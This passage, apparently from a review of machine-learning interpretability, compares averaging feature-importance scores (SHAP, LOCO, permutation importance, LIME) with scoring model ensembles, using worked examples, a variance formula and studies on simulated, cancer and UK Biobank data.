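Averaging makes scores more repeatable. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) averages a network's scores from different stages of its training, and reports that this makes the selected features more stable and finds more of the relevant ones. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), networks retrained on German credit records shared just over one of their top features on average, and some features counted towards a prediction in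 one network and against it in another. Scores averaged over 15 networks agreed with each other much better.

Repeatable scores can still be wrong, as with the ridge regression. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) makes the same point about topic models, which sort the words of many documents into themes. Finding the same themes on every run did not guarantee that they were the true ones.

### Averaging scores or averaging models

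Suppose again that the outcome is $3a + b$ plus noise, with independent features, and that two training runs give the models $2.5a + 1.2b$ and $3.5a + 0.8b$. Each has an excess risk of 0.29. Their errors are opposite, so the average of the two models is the true formula.

| Score of $a$ and $b$ | First model | Second model | Average of the scores | Score of the average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
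| SHAP at $a = 0.5$, $b = 2$ | 1.25 and 2.4 | 1.75 and 1.6 | 1.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 2 |
| Permutation importance | 15 and 2.4 | 21 and 1.6 | 18 and 2 | 18 and 2 |
| LOCO (with perfect refits) | 8.71 and 0.71 | 8.71 and 0.71 | 8.71 and 0.71 | 9 and 1 |

For SHAP, the two repairs always give the same answer. SHAP is linear in the model, so the score of an average model is the average of the individual models' scores (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021, *Partial Order in Chaos*). The same is true of integrated gradients.

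LOCO is not linear, because it uses squared errors. Both models' LOCO scores are too low by 0.29, so averaging the scores has nothing to cancel. Averaging the models cancels the errors before anyone squares them. For $B$ models $f_1, \dots, f_B$ with average $f_{\text{ens}}$, every test case with outcome $y$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(y - f_b)^2 = (y - f_{\text{ens}})^2 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(f_b - f_{\text{ens}})^2$$

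The last term measures how much the models disagree, and the ensemble's loss is lower than the average model's loss by exactly this amount. Scoring the ensembles therefore raises a feature's LOCO score by the disagreement among the full models minus the disagreement among the reduced ones.

Permutation importance was linear in the table only because $a$ and $b$ are independent there. If $a$ and $b$ are instead identical and the true function is $a$, the models $6a - 5b$ and $-4a + 5b$ both predict perfectly. Their permutation importances for $a$ are 72 and 32, which average 52. The average of the two models is $a$, whose permutation importance for $a$ is 2, the correct score.

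### How much of the error remains

Real models rarely err in exactly opposite directions. Paillard and colleagues give a formula for the usual case, in which $B$ models have partly related errors. Let $\psi_\star$ be a feature's true LOCO importance, $\psi^{\text{sub}}$ the average of the models' scores, $\psi^{\text{ens}}$ the score of the ensemble and $r$ the correlation between any two models' predictions. Under squared loss, their proposition is

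$$\psi^{\text{ens}} - \psi_\star = \left(r + \frac{1-r}{B}\right)(\psi^{\text{sub}} - \psi_\star) + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

The factor in brackets is the standard formula for how much averaging reduces variance. With unrelated models, $r$ is zero and ten models leave a tenth of the error. With $r = 0.5$, ten models leave 55 percent of it, and with $r = 0.9$ they leave 91 percent. In these last two cases, adding more models soon helps little, since a hundred models still leave 50.5 percent with $r = 0.5$ and 90.1 percent with $r = 0.9$.

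The feature with a true importance of 0.05 had an estimated LOCO score of −0.02, an error of −0.07. With ten models and $r = 0.5$, the formula gives an ensemble score of about 0.01, so the feature looks useful. With $r = 0.9$, the score remains negative, at about −0.01.

The variance formula requires $r$ to describe how two models' predictions for the same input would vary together if someone repeated the whole study with new data. This differs from the correlation between two models' predictions across test cases, which is high for any two good models because both follow the outcome. An analyst with one dataset cannot observe $r$ directly.

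The proof also needs an assumption that the proposition does not state. It splits each model's excess risk into a squared bias and a variance. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging over endless repetitions of the training, and the variance comes from the differences between repetitions. An ensemble has the same bias as its members, and Paillard and colleagues drop the bias terms for that reason. But LOCO compares a full model with a reduced one, and the terms vanish from that comparison only if these two models have equal squared biases. In general, apart from random error,

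$$\psi^{\text{ens}} - \psi_\star = \bigl(\text{bias}_{-j}^2 - \text{bias}^2\bigr) + \left(r + \frac{1-r}{B}\right)\bigl(\text{Var}_{-j} - \text{Var}\bigr)$$

where the subscript $-j$ marks the reduced model. Even this version assumes that $r$ is the same for the full and the reduced models. The table shows what happens with ten models and $r = 0.5$ when the errors have different origins.

| Origin of the errors | Full model: squared bias + variance | Reduced model: squared bias + variance | Error of the average score | Error of the ensemble's score |
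|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 0 + 0.10 | 0 + 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Unequal biases | 0.08 + 0.02 | 0.01 + 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Errors that cancel | 0.02 + 0.08 | 0.09 + 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the ensemble does not repair the score, because all the error comes from bias. In the third row, it makes a correct score wrong, because it removes much of one error but little of the other.

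The biases of the full and reduced models probably differ most for features that matter and are hard to learn. If a network stops training after learning nine tenths of a feature's effect, the full model has a bias that the reduced model, which omits the feature, does not. Adding more networks will not correct the score. The proposition is therefore best read as describing how ensembles affect variance.

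### Tests on functions with known answers

Paillard and colleagues tested both repairs on three common synthetic benchmark functions. Each dataset had 20 features, some irrelevant or nearly so, and as much noise as signal. In the main benchmark, they trained neural networks on 512 rows, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and treated the importance estimated from 100,000 rows as the correct answer.

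Scoring the ensemble gave more accurate LOCO scores on all three functions and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. The advantage also appeared for SAGE, for random forests and for a harder problem with 100 features. It was larger when the models were trained on different resamples of the rows than when they differed only in the randomness of training, probably because models trained on the same rows share whatever is misleading in them.

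The gain was negligible for conditional feature importance and permutation importance, although the ensembles predicted substantially better than single models. There was no gain for integrated gradients, because the two repairs are identical for that method. The result for permutation importance may not extend to strongly dependent features, because the features were independent in one of the functions and had a correlation of only 0.3 in the other two, much weaker than in the $6a - 5b$ example.

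The choice of functions favoured ensembles in another way. Paillard and colleagues picked functions that both networks and forests can learn almost perfectly from enough noiseless data, so that they could set approximation error aside. Ensembles cannot reduce approximation error, so this choice isolated the errors that they do reduce. An analyst whose model family does not suit her data should expect less improvement from an ensemble.

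A more realistic test used data from 572 breast cancer patients on 50 genes, ten of which had known links to the cancer's subtypes. Paillard and colleagues shuffled the other 40 genes across patients to make them irrelevant. LOCO scores from ensembles of ten models found the ten known genes sooner than averaged scores did. However, the shuffling also removed any correlation between the known genes and the other 40, and such correlations are a main reason irrelevant genes get high scores in real tissue.

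### Proteins and body mass index

In their largest study, Paillard and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers, to find out which blood proteins help predict body mass index. The study covered 46,382 people and 2,922 proteins. They first kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual linear associations, then trained ten boosted-tree models on resamples of the data. The ensemble explained 62 percent of the variation in body mass index, compared with 54 percent for the average single model.

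Both repairs gave high LOCO scores to well-known markers of obesity such as leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. The results differed for two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. The ensemble gave these proteins clearly positive scores, but the error bars around their averaged scores largely overlapped zero. Paillard and colleagues favour the ensemble's scores because earlier research links both proteins to insulin and fat mass.

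That support is weaker than it seems, because LOCO measures what a protein adds to the other 49, and a protein can have a well-established link with obesity and still add nothing to them. The study shows that the choice of repair changes the findings, but it doesn't show which findings are right, because nobody knows the true LOCO scores.

The single models were also a weak comparison because their settings varied widely, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1. The learning rate controls how much of each new tree's correction is added to the model. A rate of 1 adds the full correction, which tends to cause overfitting. One carefully tuned model might have come closer to the ensemble.

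### Averaging ten good models

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, the review that found that many business papers present SHAP scores as facts about the data. For each of their 81 simulated datasets, they took ten of the most accurate models, from several families and all within three percentage points of the best. They averaged the ten models' SHAP or LIME scores and compared the averages with the single best model's scores.

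They judged the scores on direction and strength. Direction was whether a feature's score and the true outcome move the same way when the feature changes. Strength was the rank correlation between the fitted model's importance ranking and the ranking that SHAP or LIME gives when applied to the true formula. Because both rankings come from the same method, a low correlation points to a fault in what the model learned rather than to a mismatch between scores and coefficients.

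Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of averaging, but in both it helped only a little. They report in the main text that it improved direction for SHAP, and in the appendix that direction for SHAP became significantly worse and only LIME's rankings significantly improved. A minority of datasets still had much worse scores than the rest. For the single best models, SHAP's rank correlation with the truth had fallen to about 0.5 in the worst cases.

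These findings are consistent with those of Paillard and colleagues, whose gains were for LOCO and SAGE. Because SHAP is linear, averaging the ten models' SHAP scores is equivalent to explaining an ensemble of the ten, provided that their outputs are on the same scale. The second repair, explaining the ensemble itself, would therefore not have fixed the bad cases.

### The disagreement that an average hides

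Wang and colleagues put the ten models to better use by checking whether agreement among them went with correct scores. They measured how well the models' explanations agreed and how often the models made the same predictions. The table gives the correlation of each measure with correctness across datasets.

| | Strength, SHAP | Strength, LIME | Direction, SHAP | Direction, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
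| Agreement between explanations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Agreement between predictions | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When the models' explanations agreed, their importance rankings were usually close to the truth. Agreement between explanations was a much weaker guide to direction, and agreement between predictions was almost useless for judging a ranking. Wang and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between explanations as a warning not to trust any single model's explanation, but they do not treat agreement as a guarantee.

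The two lines of research diverge here. An analyst who follows Paillard and colleagues gets one score per feature from one ensemble, often a more accurate score than those it replaces. But the ensemble gains this accuracy by averaging out the differences between its members, which she could have used to judge whether to believe the ranking. Rerunning the procedure would not reveal the problem, because two ensembles produce more similar scores than two single networks do.

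Laberge and colleagues trained five networks on data from a formula in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play exactly the same role. They then explained a prediction at a point where the two features had equal values, so the correct SHAP scores are equal. The average of the five networks predicted better than any single network, with a typical error of 0.42 compared with 0.47 to 0.62, but it still gave $x_2$ a score of 4.65 and $x_1$ a score of 3.90.

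Four of the five networks had ranked $x_2$ first. The other network was the second most accurate, but the average hid its different ranking. The split was also unremarkable, since at least four of the five would agree 37.5 percent of the time if each were equally likely to rank either feature first. Laberge and colleagues would report that both features matter more than the other two in the data and leave their order open.

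An average of several models' explanations can fail to describe any model. When Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 regressions, 43 of them reported a list of genes that combined the top-ranked genes from strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any regression they had fitted. An ensemble avoids this problem because it is a real model whose accuracy the analyst can test.

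Bensmail also rebuilt a published search for biomarkers and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 refits. A reader who saw only the 50 genes would have had no reason to suspect this variation. The analyst has already trained the models, so publishing the spread of their scores next to the combined score takes little extra work.

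### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement is a useful warning only for errors that differ between models. One can write each model as

$$f_b = f^* + s + u_b$$

where $s$ is the error that all the models share and $u_b$ is the error peculiar to model $b$. Comparing the models reveals only the $u_b$, and averaging them removes only the $u_b$. What remains in the ensemble is mostly $s$, which no comparison between its members can detect.

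A shared model family is one source of $s$. If the outcome is whether two fair coins land differently, every additive model learns to give both coins zero weight. A thousand such models would all score both coins as unimportant, even though the coins together determine the outcome.

Combining models also doesn't correct a bias they all share because they were trained with the same optimiser. In the problem with three clusters, each network trained by gradient descent ignores the second feature, so an ensemble of them would ignore it too.

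Errors that come from the dataset are the hardest to remove by combining models, because a chance correlation in the rows affects forests, networks and regressions alike and mostly survives resampling.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets to measure how much agreement between SHAP rankings depends on the model family. For cases on which all five models made the same prediction, the average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the regression. Someone who combined only tree-based models would have missed much of the disagreement.

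Part of the gap may come from the software, because Thackshanaramana used a different version of SHAP for the trees than for the regression. With LIME, which treated all the models alike, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations.

In the same study, boosted trees retrained with new random seeds on the same rows gave identical rankings, with a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana concludes that chance in training plays no part in the disagreement between model families. But the models used default settings, and Bensmail notes that boosted trees are deterministic unless the software samples rows or features at random. The study therefore probably compared a model with an exact copy of itself, which cannot show whether chance in training matters.

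Combining different families of models is safer, but requiring them to agree can exclude a gene that one family detects well and the others miss. Bensmail pooled regressions, neural networks and boosted trees and kept only the genes that ranked highly in at least 70 percent of the models. The pooled list contained 6 of the 16 genes most typical of strongly regularised regressions, while boosted trees alone had kept 13.

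Wang and colleagues also found high correlations between agreement and correct rankings under favourable conditions. Their ten models belonged to several families, so their errors had less in common than those of ten copies of one network. Each dataset had 5,000 rows and little noise, so there were few chance associations for all ten models to learn. With 50 noisy rows, ten models from ten families could agree on the same irrelevant feature, and detecting the mistake would require new data.
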